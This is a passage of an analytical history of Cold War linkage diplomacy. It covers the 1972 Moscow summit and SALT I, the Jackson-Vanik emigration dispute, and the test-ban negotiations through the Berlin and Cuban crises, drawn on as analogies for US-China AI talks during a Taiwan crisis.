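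Kissinger had more success when he linked subjects that Moscow controlled. By now he and Dobrynin were handling the most important business privately, bypassing the State Department. In January 1971 Kissinger proposed to Nixon that negotiations on access to West Berlin should depend on progress in SALT, and that SALT should depend on Soviet willingness to freeze its build-up of offensive missiles. Moscow had wanted to conclude a treaty on missile defences first. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would conclude it together with an agreement on offensive missiles. Soviet leaders could meet Washington's request by limiting their own missiles, without having to persuade a third government or abandon an ally, and in return they would get limits on American defences that worried them.

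The American opening to China then helped bring about a Moscow summit, which two years of delay had failed to do. In July Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing and arranged for Nixon to visit, and Nixon announced the trip on television. When Kissinger next saw Dobrynin, he found him "almost beside himself with protestations of goodwill". Brezhnev invited Nixon to Moscow the following month. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who attended the summit, and Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who helped prepare it and later defected, agreed with Kissinger that the opening to China did much to speed it up.

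### Haiphong

North Vietnam launched a large offensive against the South at the end of March 1972, using Soviet weapons. Nixon let Kissinger go to Moscow in secret from 20 to 24 April, chiefly to discuss the offensive. During the trip, Nixon sent several messages telling him not to discuss other subjects if the Vietnam talks went badly, which was linkage in its plainest form. The talks did go badly, but Kissinger, the man most associated with linkage, discussed arms control anyway because an agreement was within reach. The Soviets agreed to freeze missile numbers for five years and to include submarines. Nixon was angry but accepted the results.

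On 26 April Nixon said on television that air and naval attacks on North Vietnam would continue as long as its offensive did. He revised the speech himself and added a passage on what was at stake beyond South Vietnam, according to *Summit in the Balance*, the part of the diplomatic record covering these weeks. But the South Vietnamese were losing ground, and by early May he and Kissinger had agreed that they needed to do something more drastic. Kissinger thought heavier bombing would lead Moscow to call off the summit, and he proposed that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation. Nixon leaned the same way until Treasury Secretary John Connally argued that whoever cancelled would take the blame. On 8 May Nixon announced that he had ordered the mining of Haiphong harbour and was resuming the bombing of the Hanoi–Haiphong area.

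Three days later the Soviet foreign trade minister visited the White House. When reporters asked him whether the summit was still on, he replied, "Was there any doubt?"

The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972) reconstructs the Soviet leadership's arguments over receiving Nixon in the fortnight before the Moscow summit. CIA analysts finished it on 26 May, while Nixon was still in Moscow, and inferred the private arguments from travel schedules, newspaper coverage and other outward signs. The Soviet public statement of 11 May committed the government to nothing. One member of the Politburo, the party's ruling body, postponed a trip abroad, and Soviet ships made the first moves towards a show of force in the Gulf of Tonkin. For Brezhnev, receiving Nixon meant meeting a president who was bombing a communist ally. *Kremlin Politics* concludes that he settled the matter around 15 May and called the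 party's Central Committee together on the 19th to endorse his decision. Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader and the most outspoken opponent of détente, lost his post within days. Brezhnev seems to have needed the support of the defence minister and the party's senior ideologist to manage this, and he probably owed them something afterwards.

Shevchenko, however, wrote that the leaders were by then so committed to the summit that they never seriously considered cancelling it. The two accounts are similar, since the CIA also found that preparations never stopped. Brezhnev may have had to defend himself against colleagues who wanted to cancel, even if he never meant to do so.

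West Germany partly explains why Moscow avoided a public break with Washington over the mining. The Soviet Union badly wanted the treaties that the West German government had signed with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970, which accepted Europe's existing borders. CIA analysts judged that Brezhnev had staked more of his prestige on these treaties than on the summit. The parliament in Bonn was about to vote on them, and the government had almost no majority. The mining nearly derailed the treaties. On 9 May the Soviet ambassador in Bonn appeared to go back on an understanding about a resolution to accompany the vote, and parliament postponed the vote for a week. He later blamed confusion in Moscow over Vietnam. A public break with Washington could have led parliament to reject the treaties, which passed on 17 May.

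They cannot be the whole reason, because after the 17th Brezhnev could have cancelled at much less risk to them. He also had to think about China, which Nixon had visited in February. Cancelling the Moscow visit would have left the Americans on speaking terms with China but not the Soviet Union. In *Mr Nixon’s Mission to Moscow. Search for Status Quo*, the Indian columnist Jain argued at the time that withdrawing the invitation was the only real punishment open to Moscow, but that it would have set back Soviet efforts in Europe and made Chinese diplomats' work easier.

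In January Brezhnev had written to Nixon that he also wanted positive decisions on trade at the summit, and the American agenda included grain sales, lower tariffs and help with Siberian gas. Kissinger had deliberately left these until last because he regarded most economic dealings as favours to the Soviets. The Soviets made their large grain purchases only that summer, after a poor harvest, when Washington offered $750 million in credit, so food was at most one of several attractions of the May summit for them.

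So Moscow kept the summit separate from the Vietnam War because it had a great deal to lose by linking them and comparatively little at stake in Haiphong. The blockade of an ally's harbour was embarrassing, but Soviet territory was not in dispute. The Soviet decision of May 1972 is therefore weak evidence that China would keep AI talks going through a crisis over Taiwan.

### What Nixon and Brezhnev signed

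Brezhnev told Nixon at their first meeting, on 22 May, that it had not been easy to go ahead with the summit after the American actions in Vietnam. Soviet leaders repeated this throughout the week. According to Kissinger's memoirs, on the evening of the 24th Brezhnev, Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Nikolai Podgorny took turns attacking Nixon over the war for about three hours at a country house, and then everyone sat down to a good-humoured dinner. The arms negotiations resumed that night. Soviet leaders could later show Hanoi a record of what they had said about the war.

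The ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May, allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around one of its missile fields. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that neither country could join them into a nationwide defence. The Interim Agreement, signed the same day, set unequal ceilings on launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles on land | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
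| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| Long-range bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

Each side had to retire older launchers to reach its submarine ceiling. When Kissinger first suggested in March that Moscow might have more submarines than Washington, a puzzled Dobrynin said, "There must be some angle", and asked what it was. Kissinger told him there was none. He reckoned that the Soviets could keep a smaller share of their submarines on patrol, and the United States was well ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Rogers and Smith understood this but still worried about how the numbers would look. They were right to, because Congress approved the agreement but also adopted a resolution from Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty leave the United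 States with lower levels than the Soviet Union.

On 29 May Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of Basic Principles for relations between their countries. They promised to show restraint, avoid dangerous confrontations and not seek unilateral advantage at the other's expense. Soviet leaders saw the text as an American acknowledgement that the Soviet Union was an equal superpower. It also put in writing the restraint that Nixon had asked for in 1969, though with no means of enforcement. Nixon had not told his secretary of state about the draft, so Brezhnev arranged to bring it up in a way that would not embarrass Nixon.

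Officials had also prepared smaller agreements on space, health, the environment and science. Another, negotiated almost entirely by naval officers, aimed to prevent dangerous incidents between warships.

### Did linkage work?

The documents reveal no effect on Vietnam from withholding the arms talks. Moscow passed on messages, and after the summit it sent Hanoi a summary of the conversations and offered a visit by Podgorny to explain them, but Dobrynin told Kissinger that Hanoi had not yet replied, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In October 1972 the North Vietnamese dropped their demand for the removal of South Vietnam's president, and a peace agreement followed in January. Seeing Brezhnev toast Nixon may have helped to persuade them, but so may the failure of their offensive, the bombing, and Washington's acceptance that their troops could stay in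 the South.

Soviet–American discussions of the Middle East in 1969 produced no settlement. In early 1970, a few months after SALT opened, Moscow sent its own air-defence crews and pilots to Egypt. Any incentive for restraint that SALT gave Moscow was not strong enough to prevent the deployment.

The outcome on Berlin was better. The four occupying powers reached an agreement in September 1971, though Moscow's main incentive was probably that Bonn would not ratify its treaties without one. Washington's firmest gain was in arms control itself, where it got limits on offensive missiles as well as on defences. Even this took time, and during the delay of 1969 Soviet crews were building missile silos while the United States was testing missiles with several warheads. In 1970 neither side would accept the other's terms for a ban on those warheads, and SALT I did not limit them.

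Kissinger defended the policy in *White House Years* on broader grounds. He distinguished between deliberately linking two subjects in a negotiation and recognising that a great power's actions are connected whether diplomats like it or not. His best evidence is from May 1972, when Moscow had so much to gain from Washington that Nixon could mine Haiphong without losing the summit. That was a real achievement, but it came more from building up what Moscow stood to gain, with China in the background, than from withholding anything. The episode also fits poorly with the letter of 4 February 1969, since confrontation in Vietnam and cooperation over missiles proved possible in the same week.

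The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in *Strategies of Containment* (1982) that linkage overestimated Moscow's control over events elsewhere. Soviet diplomats had told the Americans the same thing from the start, and Hanoi's unanswered messages support it, though the claim was also convenient for Moscow. Supplying Hanoi's army with tanks gave Moscow some influence over it, but Dobrynin had told Kissinger in April 1969 that Moscow would not use its supplies as leverage. Moscow could have provided part of what Washington asked for, but no arms talks would have made up for the standing it would have lost among communist countries.

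Raymond Garthoff, who had served on the American SALT delegation, made a different criticism in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985), arguing that the two governments meant different things by détente and that Washington expected restraint from Moscow that it did not practise itself. Nixon's actions support this argument. A day after signing a pledge not to seek unilateral advantage, he flew directly from the Soviet Union to Tehran and promised the Shah access to some of the most advanced American weapons.

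Garthoff also faulted how Nixon and Kissinger negotiated. Kissinger needed the private channel to control what he offered and when, because Rogers and his diplomats would have separated the issues. But he failed to press there for including submarines in the May 1971 understanding, and adding them later took much more bargaining. At the summit, while Smith's delegation was still in Helsinki, Brezhnev accepted an American proposal to keep the defensive sites 1,500 kilometres apart, unaware that the negotiators had already settled on 1,300.

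Recent archival work suggests that arms talks were a poor thing to withhold because the United States needed them too. The Office of the Historian's editors observe that Nixon and Kissinger saw SALT as a tool for achieving linkage. But both governments also had other uses for it. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain shared problems, including the future of Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons and discontent among their own allies and citizens. John Maurer, whom Cameron quotes, stresses competition, and his *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) describes an administration that hoped to slow the growth in Soviet missile numbers while keeping its own lead in technology. On either view, the United States lost something each month it stayed away from the talks. In the summer of 1969, for example, Nixon was telling senators that he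 needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip, an argument he could not have sustained for long without talks.

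## Demands about Soviet internal affairs: emigration and human rights

Nixon and Kissinger had asked Moscow to change its conduct abroad, but in the autumn of 1972, a few months after the Moscow summit, members of Congress began asking it to change its emigration policy. Soviet leaders regarded emigration as a matter for Soviet law, so of all the American uses of linkage, this one came closest to a demand about sovereignty. The parallel with Taiwan is loose, because letting people leave meant losing prestige and some skilled workers, but no territory.

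### The exit tax and the amendment

In August 1972 the Soviet government ordered emigrants with higher degrees to repay the cost of their education before they left. The charge for undergraduate study alone could reach $14,900, according to the Appeal of Conscience Foundation's *USSR imposes education fees for Jews wanted to emigrate*. The requirement mainly affected Jews, the largest group then trying to leave.

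That October the two governments signed a trade agreement. Moscow would repay debts from the Second World War, and Washington would grant most-favoured-nation status, which meant charging Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most of its trading partners. Only Congress could change the tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment that would withhold that status, along with government credits and any further commercial agreement, from communist countries that restricted emigration. The Senate Finance Committee's *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974) reproduces the text, which would apply to any country that denied its citizens the right to emigrate, put more than a nominal tax on emigration, or charged people more than a nominal sum for wanting to leave.

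The Politburo discussed the problem on 20 March 1973. A KGB study from about that time found that only 13% of emigrants in the first rush had a college education, as The Forward reports, so giving up the tax would cost little. Two days after the Politburo meeting, Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with Kremlin connections, wrote that officials would stop collecting the tax without repealing the law, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Victor Louis Says USSR Will No Longer Implement Head Tax* (1973). On 30 March Moscow sent the White House a private message on emigration and the tax, which Kissinger read aloud to American Jewish leaders in April, as the Office of the Historian recounts.

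Moscow gave way on the tax only after Jackson had publicly threatened to block the trade agreement, though Kissinger later credited quiet diplomacy. Most likely, Jackson's threat pressured Soviet leaders to yield, and the private channel let them do so without admitting it.

Jackson kept his amendment, which 76 senators supported. He said people had been "fooled" into thinking the tax was the only problem, according to JTA's *Jackson to Stand Firm on Amendment Despite Brezhnev*. Vanik feared that Moscow might relax its policy only until it got the lower tariffs. The House passed the amendment in December 1973.

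### The letters of October 1974

In the spring of 1974 Jackson and two other senators, Jacob Javits and Abraham Ribicoff, agreed to try a compromise. Kissinger would ask Soviet leaders to clarify their domestic practices and then describe them in a letter to Jackson. The Soviet government would not have to sign anything. Kissinger discussed the matter with Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko in Geneva, Cyprus and Moscow.

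*Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson, 1974) contains the resulting agreement. Kissinger wrote that he had received assurances that Soviet authorities would not punish applicants, for instance by firing them. They would process applications in order and without discrimination, though people with certain security clearances would have to wait, and they would leave the tax suspended. He added that the United States assumed emigration would rise promptly from its 1973 level. Jackson's reply set a benchmark of 60,000 visas a year, compared with about 35,000 in 1973. In return, the president could waive the amendment's restrictions for 18 months. Congress would then review extensions, eventually every year, so Moscow's emigration record would regularly come up in American politics.

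Jackson, Javits and Vanik met President Ford on 18 October. Ford seemed uneasy about how Brezhnev would take the announcement, and Jackson promised, "I won't bring the Soviet Union in", according to the Office of the Historian. Jackson then held a press conference at the White House, released both letters, and predicted that emigration would exceed 60,000 a year because more than 130,000 people were already waiting.

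Kissinger was in Moscow six days later. In the White House's *Kissinger/Brezhnev Talks in Moscow* (1974), Brezhnev complained that he had never promised a number of emigrants. He was right, and Kissinger agreed with him. Brezhnev also said that only about 14,000 people wanted to leave, which was almost certainly too low, since twice that many left in 1978. He hit the table as he refused to accept 18 months of ordinary tariffs as a "gift".

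On 26 October Gromyko gave Kissinger a letter rejecting the idea that Moscow had made any commitments. He wrote that Soviet officials had merely explained existing law, and that the number of people wishing to leave was falling. In a report held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Kissinger told Ford that either the understanding still stood and Moscow was only denying that it was new, or Moscow was giving notice that nothing would change. Kissinger favoured going ahead, because he thought Soviet leaders would "perform quite well for fear of strengthening Jackson". He also reported that the publicity was hurting Soviet relations with Arab governments.

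Kissinger warned in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December that Moscow would immediately repudiate any claim of a formal agreement. His prepared statement did not mention that Gromyko had already done much of this in a letter. The Soviet news agency TASS published the letter on 18 December, five days after the Senate passed the trade bill.

### The limit on credits and the Soviet rejection

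Congress was also finishing a bill on the Export-Import Bank, which lends money to foreign buyers of American goods. Senator Adlai Stevenson III had added a provision limiting new loans to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years unless Congress approved more. The 1972 grain credit had been more than twice that amount.

In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin, 'Record of a Conversation'* (1974), Dobrynin described telling Kissinger over breakfast on 18 December that $75 million a year in credit was next to nothing for two such large countries. Moscow had been able to borrow without special conditions since 1972, so the new laws would leave it worse off than when détente began. By Dobrynin's account, Kissinger had not understood how bad the credit bill was. Kissinger telephoned his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, shouted at him for not warning him, and hung up. He then admitted to Ford that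 the administration had concentrated on Jackson's trade amendment and neglected the credits.

Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975, and on 14 January the administration announced that Moscow would not bring the 1972 agreement into force on those terms. JTA's *Jewish Leaders Dismayed* reports that American Jewish leaders suggested the credit limit, the short duration of the trade benefits and Kremlin politics might all have contributed. Jackson too seems to have thought the money mattered, since Kissinger told Dobrynin that one of Jackson's aides had proposed raising the limit to $1 billion. In terms of the bargaining model, Stevenson had reduced what Moscow would gain by complying just as Jackson's press conference increased what it would lose. We therefore cannot tell from the rejection how Moscow would have responded to the emigration terms alone.

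The dispute over sovereignty destroyed the trade agreement that Congress had tied to emigration, but Moscow did not retaliate in the arms control talks. Ford and Brezhnev had met at Vladivostok in November 1974, a month after the letters, and agreed on the outline of SALT II. The day after the rejection became public, Dobrynin had Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to lunch. They discussed a message from Brezhnev urging progress on everything else, according to another *Record of a Conversation* from Dobrynin's journal (1975).

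### What the emigration figures show

*A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2021) gives the number of Jews and their relatives, in thousands, who left each year on Israeli visas.

| Year | To Israel | Elsewhere | Total | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | No figure | 1.0 | |
| 1971 | 13.0 | 0.05 | 13.05 | Moscow relaxes its limits |
| 1972 | 31.4 | 0.25 | 31.65 | Moscow summit; exit tax; trade agreement |
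| 1973 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 34.8 | Moscow suspends the tax; the House passes the amendment |
| 1974 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 20.6 | Kissinger and Jackson exchange letters |
| 1975 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 13.2 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 | |
| 1977 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 16.8 | Carter speaks out on human rights |
| 1978 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 28.9 | |
| 1979 | 17.3 | 34.1 | 51.4 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II |
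| 1980 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 21.5 | Aftermath of the invasion of Afghanistan |

The American Jewish Year Book (1977) reports that 32,049 people arrived in Vienna in 1973, almost 3,000 fewer than Tolts reports, but it shows the same rise and fall.

Kissinger told the Senate that emigration had grown from 400 in 1968 to about 33,500 in 1973 during a period of improving relations and private appeals. This is true, but the first big jump came in 1971, before the summit and the trade agreement, and the 1973 peak came during Jackson's public campaign. The increase also did not mean that Moscow had accepted a right to emigrate. The number of refuseniks, people denied permission to leave, was growing too, according to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*.

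The fall in emigration in 1974 came too early for the October letters to have caused it. Dutch diplomats handled Israeli visas in Moscow. Their figures, reported in the CIA's *Soviet Union Eastern Europe* (1975), dropped sharply between the last quarter of 1973 and the first quarter of 1974, then held steady from April at about 1,600 a month. The House vote of December 1973 may have contributed, as may the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, which made Israel more dangerous to move to. The Dutch blamed harassment by Soviet officials and growing indecision among possible applicants. In 1974 Kissinger privately told the Israeli ambassador that Jackson's amendment was to blame, but that December he told the Senate he could only speculate.

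He had a better case in 1975, when emigration fell again, by more than a third, after Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Dobrynin's record of the January lunch complicates even that case. Kissinger and Rockefeller apparently advised Moscow to keep emigration at its current, lower level for the moment, since an increase would encourage opponents of détente. Dobrynin may have sharpened the advice to please his superiors. If he reported it accurately, the administration was blaming Jackson for low emigration while asking Moscow not to increase it.

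Emigration then almost quadrupled between 1975 and 1979, even though the amendment remained in force and the Soviet Union received no trade benefits in return. Soviet leaders may have hoped this would win Senate votes for SALT II and a waiver of the trade restrictions. The Heritage Foundation's *Most Favored Nation Status* noted that the American opening to China had revived discussion of ordinary tariffs for communist countries.

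More people also wanted to leave. Applicants needed an invitation from Israel. Relatives there sent an average of 39,000 a year in 1974–77, then 107,212 in 1978, according to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*. Campaigners for Soviet Jews attributed the increase to worsening antisemitism, a failing economy, the help available to immigrants in the West, and a rumour that applications would close before the 1980 Moscow Olympics. By 1979 two-thirds of those leaving were going to countries other than Israel, mostly the United States.

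The next decline in emigration began before the invasion of Afghanistan. In May 1979 officials in Odessa began widely refusing applicants whose invitations came from anyone but close relatives, and the practice spread to other cities. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II a month later, so the timing fits poorly with the theory that Moscow was releasing people to win support for the treaty. Local officials may have had different aims from Brezhnev, or the number of applicants may have alarmed the leadership. The yearly emigration totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

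### The case for the amendment

Jackson's supporters thought the United States should not subsidise trade with a government that held its citizens against their will. JTA's *Congressional Leaders Predict Passage of Jackson Amendment* quotes Jackson as saying there could be "no compromise with principle". If that principle is right, poor figures for 1975 are regrettable but do not refute the policy. His supporters also made the practical argument that a private assurance depended on the goodwill of whoever gave it, while a law would keep the reward on offer until Moscow changed its practice for good.

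Romania's communist government accepted the amendment's terms and received ordinary tariffs in 1975. The Soviet Union took much longer. President George H. W. Bush signed a trade agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 but held it back from Congress until the Soviet legislature passed an emigration law, which it did in May 1991. This is the best evidence that the amendment eventually worked.

The evidence that the amendment led Moscow to allow mass emigration is weaker. In 1986, twelve years after the law passed, Moscow let only 914 Jews leave, according to JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*. Tolts calculates that about 400,000 Jews and their relatives left in 1990–91, during the crisis that ended the Soviet Union. The amendment probably helped make emigration a legal right once Soviet politics had opened up, but it could not produce that opening. Meanwhile, other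 industrial countries supplied the credit and technology that the United States withheld, as Kissinger complained in JTA's *Kissinger Congress Approval of Trade Act, Ex-Im Bank Law*.

### Carter and the failed proposals of March 1977

Carter took office in January 1977 and raised human rights with Moscow at once. In February he wrote to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, and on 1 March he met another dissident, Vladimir Bukovsky, at the White House. Unlike Jackson, he attached no penalty, and he wanted arms talks to proceed. Brezhnev protested in a letter, and then in a speech on 21 March, that Washington was interfering in Soviet internal affairs.

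A week later Secretary of State Vance brought two arms proposals to Moscow. At Vladivostok Ford and Brezhnev had agreed to allow each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, including 1,320 missiles with several warheads. Carter's preferred plan would have lowered the overall limit to between 1,800 and 2,000 and the limit on missiles with several warheads to between 1,100 and 1,200. It would also have cut the number of the largest Soviet missiles by about half. His fallback kept the Vladivostok limits and postponed a decision on American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. Brezhnev rejected both proposals.

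The terms are enough to explain why. The main plan made its deepest cuts where the Soviet Union was strongest, and the fallback left American cruise missiles unrestricted for the time being. Both also reopened a bargain that Brezhnev had made personally. In October 1974 he had asked Kissinger not to bring fundamentally new proposals to Vladivostok, because he did not want to begin his first meeting with Ford with a dispute. Carter opened his own dealings with Moscow with such proposals, after announcing his aims in public.

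In May Vance and Gromyko agreed on a framework much closer to the Vladivostok accord, although Carter had not given up his position on human rights. If that position had been the main obstacle in March, it should still have blocked agreement in May. Brezhnev's anger probably made the Soviet refusal in March harsher, and may have made his colleagues less willing to seek a compromise, but there is little reason to think he would otherwise have accepted the proposals. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union also rose in 1977.

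### Private changes and public obligations

Jackson's public threat probably helped to end the exit tax, so the evidence does not support a general rule that private requests work and public demands fail. But Moscow refused to let an American politician announce that it had accepted an obligation about its own citizens, with a number attached. In his letter, Gromyko disowned the obligation but did not say that officials would resume the practices Kissinger had listed. Soviet leaders would sometimes change their emigration practices if they could call the change their own decision, which they could not do once someone else had publicly claimed victory. They could also let more people out one year and fewer the next, whereas a government has no such flexibility over whether a territory belongs to it.

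## When crises stopped arms talks, and for how long

The quarrel over emigration wrecked a trade agreement in January 1975 but did not interrupt the SALT II negotiations. Military crises put arms control under greater strain, but they seldom stopped the talks for long. A crisis could do more damage by ending the restraint both sides observed during negotiations, ruining a summit where leaders might have closed a deal, or turning senators against a finished treaty.

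### Berlin and the test-ban talks, 1958–1961

Public alarm about radioactive fallout grew after 1954, when an American nuclear test at Bikini atoll proved almost twice as powerful as expected and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Moscow proposed ending tests in 1955. The Western powers soon answered that they would stop testing only if other disarmament measures also progressed, such as ending production of nuclear material for weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Western governments were therefore using linkage inside arms control a decade before Nixon applied it to Vietnam.

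In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 to 180 land stations to monitor a nuclear test ban. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if Moscow did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, and then none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

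Khrushchev made his first threatening speech about Berlin on 10 November and issued his six-month ultimatum on the 27th. Neither side left the test-ban talks, and both made important concessions before the ultimatum expired. In January 1959 Washington and London dropped their condition that a test ban be tied to other disarmament measures. On 15 May, twelve days before the deadline, Khrushchev suggested to Eisenhower that they agree on a fixed number of inspections, which would remove the need for the veto he had been demanding. By then the foreign ministers were also in Geneva discussing Berlin, and the two sets of talks ran side by side that summer.

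The talks survived partly because nobody wanted the blame for ending them. In January 1959, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to narrow the American offer to a ban on atmospheric tests. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that Moscow could then walk out and leave Washington with all the blame, according to the American record published by Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Divisions inside the American government also helped keep the talks going. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, concluded that Eisenhower's administration found it almost impossible to break off the talks, or even change their direction much, once they were under way. The Atomic Energy Commission doubted that a ban was wise, the State Department and the president's science advisers favoured one, and the compromises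 between them tended to keep policy where it was.

Verification was a harder obstacle than Berlin. The Western powers wanted inspectors to visit the Soviet Union whenever instruments could not tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In January 1959 American scientists announced that instruments would fail to do so much more often than the Geneva experts had thought. The Americans had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years. Soviet negotiators, who had challenged the figures from the start, thought the announcement was a diversion.

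By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nevertheless agreed on the outline of a treaty. It would ban all tests except small underground ones, which the three powers would suspend for a time. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed, but the Geneva talks continued. Burr and Montford think the incident ended any chance of an agreement in Paris, but that chance may have been slim. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three inspections a year in August, while the American figure was 20.

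TIME reported that the conference adjourned in December 1960 and resumed three months later, when Kennedy's new negotiator, Arthur Dean, arrived for the 274th session. The break happened because the new president wanted time to prepare, not because of a crisis, and it lasted that long even though the conference was already running.

In Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev insisted to Kennedy that a test ban had to be part of general and complete disarmament. In 1958 he had attacked the West for imposing this kind of condition. East Germany sealed the Berlin border in August, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April.

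The Berlin crisis was only one reason for the Soviet decision to resume testing. Khrushchev's generals had been pressing him to test, much as the Pentagon had been pressing Eisenhower and then Kennedy. Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. France, which had never joined it, had carried out four tests by April 1961, and Moscow warned in May that further French tests might force it to resume its own. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts the moratorium as a success that ended in failure, and attributes the failure to doubts about verification, domestic pressure for tests and the competition for world opinion. Berlin may have affected the timing of Khrushchev's decision more than the decision itself.

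Even then, no government formally broke off the talks, as the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, pointed out that autumn in *Statement by the Prime Minister*. At the 341st session, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, presented a four-paragraph draft treaty with no provision for inspection, according to TIME's *Foreign Relations Ho Hum*. The delegates were still meeting, but the pause in testing that had given their meetings much of their value had ended, which a count of sessions would not show.

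The conference ended on 29 January 1962 after 353 meetings. TIME called it a Soviet walkout, while the State Department's history describes an adjournment forced by the Soviet claim that each country could monitor a ban from its own territory. By March, the same three governments were negotiating again in a subcommittee of the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970).

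### The Cuban missile crisis and the treaty of 1963

In late August 1962 the United States and Britain gave the full Eighteen-Nation Committee two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests, with inspections. The other left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. According to the United Nations transcript, Dean told the subcommittee the next day that the press had already reported eight explosions in a new Soviet series. Moscow rejected the partial ban. The United States and Britain had therefore proposed the basic terms of the 1963 treaty two months before the Cuban missile crisis.

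The crisis made both leaders more eager for an agreement, but they did not reach one quickly. On 19 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year after all. American negotiators came down to seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. The gap had shrunk from 17 inspections to perhaps two, but the two sides still could not close it. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, so even a few inspections posed a real risk for him.

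The two sides got past this by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In private correspondence, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, arranged a new round of talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June 1963 in a conciliatory speech that delighted Khrushchev. American officials expected little. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's choice to lead the delegation, talked of using the trip for propaganda if Moscow was going to refuse, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Then, on 2 July, Khrushchev declared in East Berlin that he would accept the partial ban.

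In the same speech he called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but did not make clear whether the test ban depended on it. The pact was awkward for the West because it would have implied some recognition of East Germany. On 12 July Harriman and the British foreign secretary, Lord Home, agreed to take up the test ban first and to make every effort to keep it separate from the pact, as the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* reports. Khrushchev did not press the point when he met Harriman three days later, but Gromyko did. On the 17th, according to the American ambassador, Kohler, in *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, Gromyko remarked that the optimism of the public communiqués would depend on progress on the pact. American diplomats in Moscow feared that he would hold up the treaty.

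The negotiators initialled the test ban treaty on 25 July, ten days after they began, and Moscow settled for a promise to keep discussing the non-aggression pact. That gave Khrushchev something to show for his demand, though the West had not accepted it. In a letter to Kennedy reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he described the promise as a positive result of the negotiations.

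Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted the treaty chiefly for his quarrel with China. If most of the world signed and Beijing refused, China would be isolated on an issue that poorer countries felt strongly about. If so, Khrushchev had good reason not to lose the treaty over a pact. Chinese leaders saw the Soviet part in the talks as directed against them, with some justification, and learned early that two great powers might use arms control against a third. Harriman was even instructed to sound Khrushchev out about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, though Khrushchev showed no interest.

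Kennedy then worked hard to win over the Senate. He promised in writing that underground testing would continue vigorously, that the treaty did not change the status of East Germany, and that he would act if anyone used Cuba to get around it. On the day the hearings opened, the Atomic Energy Commission tested a nuclear device underground in Nevada. One Senate subcommittee still concluded that the treaty would bring serious military disadvantages. The full Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who was majority leader when SALT II reached the Senate 16 years later, voted against it.

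### Czechoslovakia, 1968–1969

Soviet leaders practised linkage over Vietnam before Nixon did. From 1965 they froze relations with Washington because of the war, but American diplomats in Moscow called the freeze "controlled" because it allowed exceptions for anything the Kremlin badly wanted. One exception was the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which the American ambassador thought Moscow pursued because it could not afford an arms race in space. Moscow made no such exception for missile talks that June, when Johnson raised them with Premier Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to the Office of the Historian, Kosygin wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first. He agreed to the talks a year later, with the war still going on.

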